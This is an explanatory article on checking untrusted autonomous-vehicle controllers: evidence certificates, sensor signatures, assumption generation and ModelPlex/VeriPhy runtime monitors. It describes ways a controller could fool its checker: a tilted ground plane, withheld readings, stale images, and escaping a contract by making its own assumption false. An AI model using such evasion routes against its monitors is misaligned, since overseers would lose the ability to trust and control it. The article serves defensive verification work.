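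The team therefore designed a certificate that combines data from both sensors. Along with the image and the curves, the controller sends LiDAR points that lie on the supposed lane lines, and the checker confirms that these points are on the road surface. To find the points, the controller calculates each pixel's direction and looks for a LiDAR beam that went in the same direction. Most pixels fall between two of the LiDAR's widely spaced rows, so Richmond used only those where a lane line crosses a row. Her calculation assumes that the camera and the LiDAR are in the same place, which is approximately true.

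The researchers imitated the barrier by laying one strip of tape on the floor and raising another on a platform. In the car's camera image, the two strips looked like an ordinary lane. The checker rejected the certificate because the LiDAR points on the raised strip were too far above the floor.

This result depends on knowing where the floor is. The controller estimated the floor's position by repeatedly picking three LiDAR points, drawing the plane through them and counting how many other points lay within 0.1 m of that plane. It kept the plane with the most points nearby, provided it was low and nearly level. The certificate contained no evidence that this plane was correct, so the program that found it stayed in the trusted base. Moving that program into the checker would not have helped much, because the program is hard to verify and needs the whole scan, while the checker receives only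 the points in the certificate.

If the controller could choose the plane freely, it could defeat the test. Suppose a reflection runs along a barrier 0.5 m above the road, one lane width to the right of a real line. A plane tilted by about 8° passes through the line and the reflection. Richmond gives 14° as one possible limit on the tilt, so this plane would count as ground, and the reflection would lie exactly on it.

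Richmond designed a smaller certificate for the plane itself. It contains points from the LiDAR's lowest row, which normally hits the road close to the car, and a dense patch of points about half a metre square from elsewhere on the plane. Together, the row and the patch are enough to fix the plane. In a test on one saved scan, the checker accepted a correct certificate and rejected two faulty ones. Richmond had not finished this certificate in time for the tape experiment.

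To exclude the tilted false plane, the check must require the controller to include points from right across the lane. With a tolerance of 0.1 m, the real road within about 0.7 m of the left line also counts as part of the false plane, and that strip has room for the patch and a few points from the lowest row. Richmond's method also assumes a flat road, and she doubts that detecting a flat ground plane adds much to calculating it from the LiDAR's mounting height. Her controller sometimes took more than 20 seconds to find the plane and its evidence.

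### Why leaving evidence out must not help

The controller chooses which readings to include in the certificate, and the checker has no reason to trust that choice. Because the controller may have withheld readings, the checker can safely accept a claim only if it follows from the readings in the certificate, whatever any withheld readings might show.

Let E be the set of readings in a certificate and C(E) the set of conclusions that follow from them. If the controller removes some readings and leaves a smaller set E′, every conclusion in C(E′) is also in C(E), because removing premises never makes a new conclusion follow. The controller therefore gains nothing by hiding evidence from a checker that accepts only conclusions in C(E). Engineers should build certificates so that leaving evidence out can only weaken the claim. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and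 colleagues, similarly requires that the presence of readings be enough to support the controller's interpretation and that their absence never count in its favour.

"This space is empty" fits the rule, because a missing LiDAR return leaves a gap that the density check can find. "The traffic light is green" also fits, because a controller that hides the image of the light has no evidence for the claim. "The traffic light is not red" breaks the rule if the checker accepts it whenever the certificate shows no red light, because the controller could leave the light out. Designers can often fix such a claim by replacing it with a positive one. This is harder for "no stop sign applies here", which would need something like a signed map that lists every sign.

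No selection of readings from the visible area can imply that "no pedestrian is approaching from outside the view", because a van parked beside the road hides whoever is behind it. The nearest positive claim is that a wide enough strip beside the lane is empty. The car needs 4.5 s to stop from 20 m/s, and a pedestrian running at 3 m/s covers 13.5 m in that time. The certificate would therefore need to show up to 13.5 m of clear ground on each side, which few streets have, and it would still assume that nobody runs faster than 3 m/s.

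Guajardo and colleagues built a certificate around their rule. The controller uses camera and LiDAR data to divide the scene into objects, but the certificate contains only LiDAR points, because each has a direct physical meaning. For each object, the controller supplies a set of points and a velocity. The checker confirms that neighbouring points are close together and move at compatible speeds, which would reveal if the controller had merged a pedestrian with a car. It also divides the view ahead into cells and requires at least one point in each, so the controller cannot leave out an object. Finally, it checks that points labelled as road are at ground level and that every object is farther away than the car's stopping distance, given the speeds of the car and the object.

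They tried this in a driving simulator. One scene followed the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The checker found that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed, and would have triggered emergency braking. However, the checker cannot detect when the controller has split one object into several. It may also reject a correct certificate when the sensor's beams hit a surface almost edge-on, because neighbouring beams then land far apart.

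The certificate must have a point in every cell, but beams aimed at the sky return no light. Guajardo and colleagues have the certificate list such beams explicitly, as points at infinite distance. The controller then cannot pass off a beam it has dropped as open sky, provided that the sensor signs these entries too. But the entry records only that no light came back, so it cannot rule out a very dark object.

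### Signatures and timestamps

The sensor's signature on each reading keeps the controller from inventing evidence. In the simplest scheme that Richmond and her fellow students tested, the sensor and the checker share a secret s. For a LiDAR point p measured at time t, the sensor sends t, p and the value H(p‖t‖s). Here ‖ joins items end to end, and H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that nobody can feasibly predict or reverse. The checker computes the same hash and compares it with the one it received. A controller that changes the point or the time cannot produce the matching code, because it doesn't have s.

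In the other three schemes, the sensor signs with a private key and the checker verifies with the matching public key. The students timed all four schemes on a 2017 laptop using 100 simulated points, a little more than the 70 or so in a typical certificate.

| Scheme | Signing 100 points | Signing and verifying 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hash with a shared secret | 0.6 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Ed25519, a scheme designed for speed | 5.6 ms | 18.1 ms |
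| DSS, a US federal standard | 296.9 ms | 805.5 ms |
| RSA applied to a hash | 501.8 ms | 506.1 ms |

The LiDAR produces a scan every 50 ms, so only the shared secret and Ed25519 are fast enough. The shared secret is faster, but the manufacturer has to install it in both devices, and anyone who extracts it from the checker can forge readings. Ed25519 avoids this risk because the checker's key can only verify signatures, not create them.

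The test understates the work if the sensor has to sign every point before the controller chooses among them. At the rates measured on a laptop, signing each of the roughly 25,000 points in a scan would take about 160 ms with the shared secret and 1.4 s with Ed25519, though dedicated hardware would be faster. The sensor could instead sign each scan as a whole. The controller would then have to pass the whole scan to the checker, and Richmond's LiDAR checker could process it in about 3 ms.

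A signature alone does not stop a controller from sending an old image, such as yesterday's picture of an empty road, or a slightly older reading in place of the newest one, from before an obstacle appeared. A signed timestamp limits how old the image can be. In a test of the lane-line certificate, the checker accepted an image only if it was newer than any it had received before and no more than 0.8 s old. It also stopped the car if no certificate arrived for 0.8 s.

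The team wrote four misbehaving controllers for this test, and the checker caught all of them.

| What the controller did | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Proposed wrong lane lines | The geometric and conformance tests |
| Altered the image or its timestamp | The signature |
| Sent old images | The timestamp |
| Sent nothing | The 0.8 s time limit |

These were simple attacks in a simulation. The sensor was a program that picked dashcam pictures at random, and it shared a clock with the checker. In a car, the sensor and checker would need synchronized clocks, which would become part of the trusted base. The researchers also ran the sensor, controller, checker and actuators in separate software containers with their own network links, so that a hostile controller could not easily tamper with the rest. They considered stronger separation, such as different hardware, but chose containers for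 their speed and portability.

The two time limits can add up. The checker might accept an image that is almost 0.8 s old and then wait another 0.8 s before it brakes the car. At 20 m/s, the car would have travelled 32 m since the camera took the picture. With the same limits, a LiDAR certificate would have to show 72 m of clear road (32 m plus 40 m for braking) instead of 50 m.

### A genuine reading can still be wrong

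A valid signature proves which sensor produced a reading and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the reading is true. A camera with a dirty lens signs blurred images, and one knocked out of alignment signs images that put the lane in the wrong place. People can also falsify the physical signals that reach a sensor, which will then sign the false reading. For a clear-road certificate, a false obstacle leads to needless braking, while hiding a real one could lead to a collision.

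Some proposed defences test whether sensor readings agree with each other. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, cites methods that look for LiDAR points that behave inconsistently over time, and others that examine shadows. A solid object blocks beams from reaching the space behind it, so an apparent object with no such shadow is suspicious. Comparing scans over time would require the checker to store earlier ones, but Richmond designed hers not to store any, so that it would stay simple enough to verify.

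Sensors of different types can also check each other, as when the LiDAR exposed the raised tape that had fooled the camera. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the checker its own sensor. The controller would send the coordinates of where to look, and the checker would take the readings itself. This protects against a fault in one device but assumes that whatever corrupts one sensor leaves the other intact. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) found in simulations that false camera and LiDAR data can agree with each other and still mislead a system that combines the two.

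## How do designers find the assumptions that need evidence?

The LiDAR certificate's designers knew it had to show that the road ahead was clear, because the car was about to drive forwards. Other conditions are harder to identify. An engineer may know that a steering controller depends on perception without knowing which perception errors would take the car off the road. If the engineer chooses a condition that is too weak, the proof doesn't apply to the car, and if it is too strict, the checker stops the car needlessly. Researchers have therefore built tools that work out the condition from a model of the component.

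### The weakest assumption

Ideally, designers find the component's *weakest assumption*, the most permissive condition on its surroundings under which it still meets its requirement. The component can fail whenever its surroundings violate this condition.

Suppose a car can be in one of three positions on a road: left, centre or right. At each step, perception reports a position. The controller moves the car one position to the right if the report is "left", one position to the left if it is "right", and straight on if it is "centre". The requirement is that the car stays on the road. To find the weakest assumption, we let perception report anything and check which reports take the car off the road.

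| True position | Report "left" | Report "centre" | Report "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Moves to the centre | Stays on the left | Leaves the road |
| Centre | Moves to the right | Stays in the centre | Moves to the left |
| Right | Leaves the road | Stays on the right | Moves to the centre |

Six of the nine reports are wrong, but only two of those take the car off the road. The weakest assumption that keeps it on the road is that perception never reports one edge when the car is at the other. Engineers do not need evidence that every report is correct to establish safety.

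A monitor can't check this assumption directly because it can't observe the car's true position. But if the car starts in the centre, the reports determine every later position, so the monitor can count them instead. The number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" reports must stay between −1 and 1. When the difference is 1, the car is at the right edge, and another "left" report would take it off the road.

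### A neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft

Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues applied this method to TaxiNet, a real 24-layer network, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. TaxiNet takes a camera image of an airport taxiway and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 m of the line, and its heading must stay within 35° of the line's direction.

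The researchers modelled the controller and the plane's movement as a state machine, with position and heading each divided into three bands. They first assumed perfect perception, where every estimate gives the correct band. A model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of a model, found no violation. Any danger in the model therefore had to come from perception errors.

Next they let the estimates take any value. Their algorithm worked backwards from the states in which the plane had left the taxiway or turned too far, and ruled out the estimates that led there. The remaining sequences of estimates formed the weakest assumption. The algorithm did not use the network, so the result applies to any network that feeds the same controller.

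With three position bands, the assumption had 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and plane, and took less than a tenth of a second to compute. With 101 position bands, it had 301 states, compared with 92,709, and took 82 seconds. The modelled plane can reach 301 of the 303 combinations of 101 positions and 3 headings. The assumption needs one state for each reachable combination because it tracks where the plane must be from the commands that the estimates have triggered, much as the count does for the toy car.

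The team then used the assumption as a monitor that aborts the run if the network's estimates violate it. They measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and added the error rates to the model. The model checker confirmed that the monitored plane never broke either requirement. But the longer the plane taxied, the closer the probability of an abort came to 1, and a more accurate version of the network only slowed this down. The monitor keeps the modelled plane safe by aborting runs, so its practical value depends on how often it aborts and what happens afterward.

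The researchers also computed a version of the assumption that refers to the plane's true state, and turned it into test specifications for the network. Suppose the plane is between 2.7 m and 8 m to the right of the centre line and points more than about 12° to the right. It has to turn left, and three of the nine possible estimates make the controller do that: the correct estimate, one with the correct heading but a position near the centre line, and one with the correct position but a roughly straight heading. A tester can compare the network's output for a labelled image with this list. If the camera and network passed all such tests on every possible image, the guarantee would follow, but testers only have a sample of images.

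### How much perception error a controller can tolerate

These test specifications are a simple kind of *perception contract*, which bounds the estimation error that a controller can tolerate. The bound usually depends on the situation. For example, the car that needs 50 m to react and stop might have a controller that starts to react when the estimated distance to an obstacle falls to 60 m. Perception may then overestimate the distance by at most 10 m when the obstacle is 50 m away, but an overestimate of 100 m does no harm when it is 200 m away. Underestimates only make the car brake early.

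The error rates published with the taxiing model show how much this tolerance matters. For a plane that is off to the right and pointing right, the network estimated the position band correctly 60.2% of the time and the heading band 51.6% of the time. The model treats these errors as independent, so both are correct about 31% of the time. Including the two wrong but harmless estimates raises the acceptable share to about 74%. The other 26% would take the modelled plane outside its limits at the next step, which helps explain why the monitor eventually aborts.

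The taxiing study contrasts its method with that of Hsieh and colleagues (2022), who used training data to help find an approximation of perception that keeps the system safe, then measured how close a real network came to it. Their result is a probability, whereas the monitor provides a guarantee within the model. But the monitor has to abort to keep that guarantee, and engineers can learn how often it will from the same kind of measurement.

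### Learning the condition from tests

State machines suit components with a limited number of distinct states, but many controllers process continuously varying signals such as speed and throttle. Engineers often model these controllers in Simulink, a graphical simulation language. *Mining Assumptions for Software Components using Machine Learning* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2020) presents EPIcuRus, a tool that finds assumptions for Simulink models. Its running example is the autopilot of a small aircraft, which must reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air but can fail if the pilot gives the engine too little throttle.

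EPIcuRus repeats three steps until it succeeds or runs out of time.

1. It generates test inputs, simulates the model on each one and records whether the model met the requirement.
2. A learning algorithm looks for a condition on the inputs that separates the passes from the failures.
3. A model checker looks for an input that satisfies the condition but still leads to a violation. If the checker can show that there is none, EPIcuRus returns the condition.

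The first version learned its conditions with decision trees, which split the tests by comparing one input at a time with a constant. One branch for the autopilot required a throttle setting between 0.44 and 0.57 and a pitch wheel setting of at least 5. The lower throttle limit makes sense, since the plane needs power to climb, but the other two limits may be unnecessary, because a condition can guarantee the requirement without being the weakest one that does. The tool found an assumption for each of 18 requirements from four industrial models, about 78% of them within an hour.

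Decision trees of this kind can't express a limit on the sum or product of several inputs. A later version by Briand, Isasi Parache and their co-authors uses genetic programming, which starts with random formulas and repeatedly recombines and alters the ones that best fit the tests. They compared it with decision trees and random search on 32 combinations of a requirement and a type of input signal, running each method 100 times per combination. Genetic programming found a proven assumption at least once for 31 combinations, decision trees for 26, and random search for 22.

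In a single run, though, the methods were about equally likely to succeed, at 47.9%, 46.7% and 48.9%. Genetic programming had a clearer advantage in finding more permissive assumptions. On average, its assumptions admitted about 50 of 100 sampled inputs, compared with 30 for decision trees and 42 for random search.

The model checker is essential because a condition can fit the tests well and still be wrong. In one run, genetic programming proposed that an input must be at most 0.5855 or at least 2.0065. This condition is unsound, although "below 0.58 or at least 2" is sound. The inputs that violate the requirement lie between 0.58 and 0.5855, and a suite of 300 tests can easily miss a range that narrow.

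An assumption is sound if the model meets its requirement for every input that satisfies the assumption. EPIcuRus also accepts an assumption when the model checker shows only that no violation occurs up to a certain time step, so later violations remain possible.

Proofs also become harder as assumptions become more realistic. The model checker couldn't handle 27 of the 94 requirements the researchers considered. They also worked with engineers at the satellite company LuxSpace on a component that controls a small satellite's orientation. The assumption they wrote by hand combined five signals in ten terms, and the model checker could neither prove nor refute it. Writing it down still exposed errors in the design documents.

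When EPIcuRus searched for formulas about as complex as the handwritten assumption, the two most influential terms appeared in most of the 100 results, but the model checker proved none of those formulas. With settings that favoured simpler formulas, EPIcuRus found a proven assumption in 16 of 100 runs, each taking about six hours. All 16 were simpler and less permissive than the handwritten assumption. A certificate needs a condition that definitely supports the guarantee, so these proven assumptions are the better choice, even though they would sometimes reject safe situations.

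### Assumptions for a controller that does not exist yet

Sometimes engineers need an assumption before they have a component to analyse. In *reactive synthesis*, software constructs a controller from a specification. If the environment can make every possible controller violate the specification, engineers need to add an assumption that restricts the environment. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives a method for computing such assumptions from the specification alone.

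In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a system receives requests and cancellations and can issue grants. It must eventually grant every request, but it may not issue a grant in the step after a cancellation or another grant. If the environment cancels at every step, the system can never grant anything. Assuming that the environment never cancels would solve the problem, but a controller built on that assumption would ignore cancellations. It is enough to assume that after every request there is eventually a step without a cancellation. Even weaker assumptions work, and the paper shows that some specifications have no single weakest assumption.

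One algorithm treats the problem as a game between the system and the environment. It first forbids as few of the environment's moves as possible. It then requires the environment to make certain other moves infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to. Finding the smallest set of these required moves is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly, so the algorithm looks for a set from which it can't remove any single move, though a smaller set may exist.

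Assumptions that contain "eventually" are hard to monitor at run time. If an assumption says that cancellations eventually stop, no finite observation can show that it is false, because they might stop at the next step. To monitor it, an engineer has to add a deadline, such as "within ten steps". The new assumption is stronger, so it still supports the guarantee, but the environment is more likely to violate it.

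A controller can also satisfy its specification by making its own assumption false, because a specification of the form "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" is true whenever the assumption fails. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises to win provided that none of the players gets injured, and then injures one. If a car's contract assumes that the vehicle behind stays at least 20 m away, the car could free itself from its guarantee by braking hard for no reason and closing the gap. A certificate showing a 20 m gap would have been correct when the car issued it, but the braking would have made it out of date.

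Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. The 20 m gap fails this test, because the driver behind can't keep that distance if the car in front stops suddenly. The test does allow an assumption that the driver reacts within one second and brakes at 5 m/s² or more. Bloem and colleagues consider a requirement of this kind rather strong, and they also describe a weaker one, that the finished controller never prevent the environment from satisfying the assumption. Under that rule, engineers could keep the 20 m assumption if they built a car that never braked sharply enough to violate it.

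### Assumptions that the system can observe

An assumption is hard to support with evidence if it refers to something that the system can't measure. But an assumption that leaves out that quantity can be much more restrictive, as the toy car shows. Suppose the car's starting position is unknown. A "left" report is unsafe because the car may already be at the right edge, and a "right" report is unsafe because it may already be at the left edge. The only assumption about reports alone that still guarantees safety is that perception always reports "centre", which means the controller never steers. A monitor with access to the true position would only have to reject the two dangerous combinations of position and report.

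In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) argues that designers often can't predict which objects and agents will surround an autonomous system, let alone how they will behave. In his approach, an algorithm analyses the system to derive an assumption about its surroundings that is sufficient for the guarantee and easy to monitor while the system runs. He describes a solution to a simplified version of the problem, for planners with goals written in temporal logic.

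This approach works only on systems that an algorithm can analyse, which rules out many neural networks. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) describes a method that treats the network as a black box and learns the boundary of its operational design domain, which here means the conditions in which using the network doesn't endanger the system. The resulting monitor reads a sequence of observations and predicts whether the system is about to leave the domain. The method searches for cases in which a candidate monitor is wrong and uses them to improve it. Torfah and Seshia tried the method on a case study in automated driving. Torfah, Junges and colleagues describe VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that can produce such cases by modelling the environment and automatically searching for situations in which the system breaks its requirements.

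A learned domain can be more useful to a monitor than a manufacturer's description such as "dry motorways", because it uses signals that the car has. However, a black box cannot be checked the way EPIcuRus checks each candidate condition, with a model checker. Testing can show that the monitor predicts most exits from the domain correctly, but the monitor may still misclassify a rare combination of conditions.

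### Drafts from language models

Engineers could also use a language model to draft the assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes using such models to extract requirements from documents, draft contracts and identify missing assumptions. The paper recommends using the models only as assistants, never to decide whether a contract is valid. Engineers should check that each draft is well formed, that its conditions can all be true at once, that it traces back to a system requirement and that it agrees with the system's observed behaviour.

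The paper sets out a research agenda and argues for this advice, but it does not measure how often drafts are right. A draft can also pass the recommended checks for form and consistency and still omit the condition that matters. Comparing the draft with observed behaviour can reveal the omission only if the observations include a case where that condition failed.

Engineers can test candidate assumptions more strictly when they have a model of the component. A language model could replace the learning algorithm in EPIcuRus, and nobody would need to trust its proposals because the model checker would still check whether each one supports the guarantee. A language model might also suggest a factor that the engineers had left out, such as crosswind, because it often appears in descriptions of driving. But the model checker can't evaluate a condition about wind until someone adds wind to the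 component model.

### Conditions that the model leaves out

The automatic methods all return conditions on variables that someone has already chosen. For example, the toy car's model includes positions and reports but not wind. If a gust pushes the car from the centre to the right edge, the monitor's count stays at 0. The monitor would then accept a "left" report, which steers the car off the road. The TaxiNet monitor has the same weakness because the modelled plane always moves exactly as the controller commands.

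The proof therefore assumes that nothing else moves the plane, but the algorithm can't list this assumption because it is part of the model's rules for movement. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) warns that assumptions hidden in a model this way may not be obvious even to the people who built it. A monitor could detect the gust by comparing the plane's predicted and measured movement, provided it has an independent measurement of position. If the engineers add wind to the model and run the algorithm again, the new weakest assumption may include a limit on wind speed, but it still won't cover ice on the taxiway.

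## How can a running system check that the world still fits its verified model?

A monitor that compares measurements with the model can detect violations of unwritten assumptions, provided the violations affect a quantity in the model. For example, a gust of wind creates a gap between predicted and measured movement. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive such a monitor from the model by formal proof.

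### A model made of program steps and physics

Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. The water level is x, the maximum is m, and a controller adjusts the flow f at least once every ε seconds. The model is a *hybrid program*, which mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations. It repeats three steps:

1. The controller picks any flow f with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε. A negative flow drains the tank.
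2. A clock t starts at 0.
3. The level changes at the rate f (written x′ = f) for at most ε seconds, and never falls below 0.

The upper limit on f keeps the tank from filling before the controller can act again. The controller may pick any flow within the limits, so the proof covers every controller that respects them, including a learned one.

Let α stand for one pass through the three steps and α* for any number of passes. The notation [α*]ψ means that ψ is true after every possible run of the model, and ⟨α*⟩ψ means that ψ is true after at least one. The safety theorem is that if 0 ≤ x ≤ m at the start, then [α*](0 ≤ x ≤ m). One proves it by showing that if the level is in this range before a single pass, it is still in the range afterward.

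*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a safety theorem about a model implies the safety of the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate.

### Turning two observations into an arithmetic test

The simplest monitor would check whether the level is still below m, but its alarm would come after the tank had overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer instead ask whether the model could have produced the change from one observation to the next. If x is the old level and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ are the new readings, the question is whether this formula is true:

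⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

A computer in the tank can't evaluate this directly, because it would have to search through infinitely many flows, durations and repetitions. A theorem prover therefore simplifies the formula in advance:

1. It replaces "any number of passes" with "one pass". If one pass explains the readings, some run of the model does.
2. It replaces "the controller picks any flow" with "there is a flow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε". The readings contain the flow, so f must equal f⁺.
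3. It solves the differential equation. After T seconds the level is x + fT, and the clock reading shows that T = t⁺.
4. It simplifies the condition that the level never falls below 0. The level changes in a straight line, so it is enough to check both ends.

What remains is ordinary arithmetic:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x + f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

The prover can't prove this last formula because its truth depends on the readings, so the monitor finishes the proof at run time by putting in the numbers. Suppose the maximum level is 1, the controller runs every 2 seconds and the current level is 0.4. The highest permitted flow is then 0.3. If the controller sets the flow to 0.2, the level 2 seconds later should be 0.8. A reading of 0.9 fails the test, since the chosen flow can't account for the extra water.

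Evaluating such a formula takes time proportional to its length. Deciding whether formulas of this kind are true for all numbers can take doubly exponential time, but that work happens in advance, as in proof-carrying code.

The simplified formula implies the original one, but the reverse need not hold. If the controller ran twice between two readings, the readings could fit the model and still fail the test. The simplification can therefore cause a false alarm, but it can't make a real deviation pass.

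### What a passed check proves

Mitsch and Platzer prove that the latest observed state is safe if the system starts in a state that the safety theorem covers and every pair of successive observations passes the test. Each pass shows that the model could have moved from one state to the next. Together, these moves form a single run of the model, and the safety theorem covers every run. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies the same logic to a set of safety rules for self-driving cars.

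This result covers the moments when the sensors take readings, up to and including the latest one. ModelPlex therefore produces three kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | When it runs | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | At the start of each control cycle | The model can explain the change since the last reading |
| Controller monitor | After the controller chooses an action, before the actuators carry it out | The safety proof covers this action |
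| Prediction monitor | At the same point as the controller monitor | The system stays safe until the next cycle, even if the physics deviates from the model by up to a stated bound |

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, its controller runs every 0.5 s, and its brakes provide at least 5 m/s² of deceleration. The controller monitor lets the car hold its speed only if the gap ahead is at least 50 m, the stopping distance from the first example. If the engine may accelerate the car by up to 0.5 m/s² when it should hold the speed steady, the car could be travelling at 20.25 m/s after half a second, so the prediction monitor requires a gap of about 51.1 m.

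The prediction monitor needs the stated bound on how far the real physics can differ from the model between two readings, because no controller could guarantee safety if that difference were unlimited. The bound is therefore another environmental assumption.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated the tank with a model monitor and a controller monitor. At 4 seconds the controller proposed too much inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command with one that drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds an unexpected inflow of 0.05 raised the level faster than the model allowed. The model monitor detected this at 14 seconds, in time for the tank to drain safely. The controller monitor could not have detected it, because the controller's command was correct. The Simplex architecture would also miss this kind of deviation if its switch checks only the controller.

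The method also produced controller monitors for models of cruise control, speed limits and a ground robot. The newer of two tools generated these monitors in 2 to 23 seconds, with 78 to 163 arithmetic and logical operators in each. Checking the physics as well is harder. The older tool's model monitor for the speed-limit system had 19,850 operators, and the newer tool could not yet handle the equations involved.

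### Checking the brakes

The car's model assumes that full braking slows it by between 5 and 8 m/s². The deceleration may vary within this range, but any speed that the car can reach with varying braking it can also reach with steady braking at the average rate. The test therefore needs only the total fall in speed:

5t⁺ ≤ v − v⁺ ≤ 8t⁺

Suppose the car brakes fully for 0.1 s. The check passes only if its speed falls from 20.0 m/s to between 19.2 and 19.5 m/s. If the sensor reads 19.7 m/s, the measured deceleration is only 3 m/s² and the check fails. By then the car has travelled about 2 m. The failure does not identify the cause, which could be a wet road, worn brakes or a faulty sensor. The check also cannot detect a problem with the brakes until the car uses them.

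The stopping-distance proof doesn't need the upper limit of 8 m/s², but the limit helps catch bad readings. If a wheel locks and slides, a sensor that measures the wheel's rotation will show speed falling much faster than the car is actually slowing.

Real speed readings also contain errors. If each reading may be wrong by up to e, the measured drop in speed may be wrong by up to 2e, and the deceleration calculated over 0.1 s may be wrong by up to 20e. The table shows the verdicts for two roads.

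| Error in each reading | Wet road, measured 3 m/s² | Dry road, measured 6.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 m/s | 2 to 4 m/s²: false | 5.5 to 7.5 m/s²: true |
| ±0.15 m/s | 0 to 6 m/s²: unknown | 3.5 to 9.5 m/s²: unknown |

The wet-road verdict becomes uncertain once the error reaches 0.1 m/s, because the true deceleration could then be 5 m/s². If the system measures over 0.5 s, an error of ±0.15 m/s makes the deceleration uncertain by only 0.6 m/s², which is small enough to settle both cases, but the car on the wet road travels 9.6 m in that time.

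Engineers must decide what the monitor does when the verdict is unknown. Mitsch and Platzer put the expected error into the model. In the tank example, the controller must leave extra room for an error in the measured level, and the monitor passes if any permitted combination of errors and disturbances could explain the readings. This avoids frequent false alarms, but a pass then shows only that the readings are compatible with the assumption. With an error of ±0.15 m/s, the wet road would pass. The opposite policy treats "unknown" as a failure, which is safer but would also reject the dry road. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) later extended ModelPlex to systems that can measure only part of their state.

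### From the proof to machine code

ModelPlex produces a formula about exact real numbers, but a processor works with numbers of limited size, and a programmer or compiler could introduce an error when translating the formula into code. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a chain of tools that extends the safety proof to the program the processor runs.

The engineer gives VeriPhy a verified model and an untrusted controller. VeriPhy generates a *sandbox*, a program that runs the controller, checks its choices and the sensor readings with ModelPlex monitors, and substitutes a verified fallback for any unsafe choice. VeriPhy then replaces each real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers, one no greater than the true value and one no smaller. Comparing two intervals gives true, false or unknown. If x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, then x < x + y is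 unknown, because y might be 0. VeriPhy treats "unknown" as a failure. Finally, CakeML, a compiler proved correct, turns the sandbox into machine code.

The chain also contains a certificate much like the one in proof-carrying code. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that handles the model, exports its proof as a data object, and a separate checker rechecks it. Bohrer and colleagues proved in another theorem prover that this checker accepts only true formulas, assuming that an external solver handles the arithmetic correctly. Checking the proof for their robot took 6.5 seconds.

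The system is then guaranteed to remain in a safe state as long as the program reports no violation of the physical model. This guarantee assumes that the sensor and motor drivers work, that the untrusted controller can't tamper with the sandbox's memory, and that the program doesn't run out of memory. It also assumes exact sensor readings. The intervals could represent sensor error in principle, but the implementation enters each reading as a single point.

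The experiments used a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor accurate to within 3 cm. The robot's model allows it to drive only if the obstacle is farther away than the robot could travel before the next control cycle. At the top speed of 25 cm/s and a cycle of up to 220 ms, that distance is up to 5.5 cm. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at speeds between 10 and 25 cm/s. One controller stopped correctly, and a faulty one accelerated to top speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over at about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. The team had added a margin of about 3 cm for errors in sensing and braking, which the formal guarantee did not cover by itself.

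The researchers also moved the obstacle, and they simulated hostile obstacles and large sensor disturbances. The monitor detected the violations of the physical model. It is less clear whether the fallback then kept the robot safe in the simulations. The researchers write that it did, but in a figure caption they mention a collision caused by the environment. No theorem covers the fallback after such a violation. The paper shows individual runs and gives no false-alarm rate.

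VeriPhy's check on the physics is looser than the water-tank test. Real readings never match an equation exactly, so the monitor checks only that the robot still has enough room until the next cycle, which is all the safety proof needs. An obstacle that jumps from 75 cm to 40 cm away passes this check. The looser check prevents needless alarms but can delay a useful one. Suppose the car on the wet road starts braking 45 m from an obstacle, and the monitor checks only whether it could stop in the remaining distance at 5 m/s². The check passes until the car has travelled 12.5 m, which takes about 0.66 s. The direct check on deceleration fails after 0.1 s. The car can't stop in time in either case, but the earlier alarm leaves more time to steer away.

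*Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a web page about this line of research, reports that later work used a new logical foundation to make verified execution more robust and support more kinds of models.

### Conditions that extend over time

The brake test concerns one step, but many assumptions concern a whole sequence of events and need the operators of *temporal logic*, such as "always" and "eventually". A model checker can evaluate a temporal formula even over infinite runs of a model. A monitor has seen only the run so far, so it gives one of three verdicts:

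- *True* means that every possible continuation satisfies the formula.
- *False* means that no possible continuation satisfies it.
- *Unknown* means that the answer depends on what happens next.

| Condition | When it becomes true | When it becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking always gives at least 5 m/s² | Never, because later braking may be weaker | At the first weak braking |
| The car eventually stops | When it stops | Never, because it may stop later |
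| The car stops within 5 s | If it stops by then | If it is still moving after 5 s |

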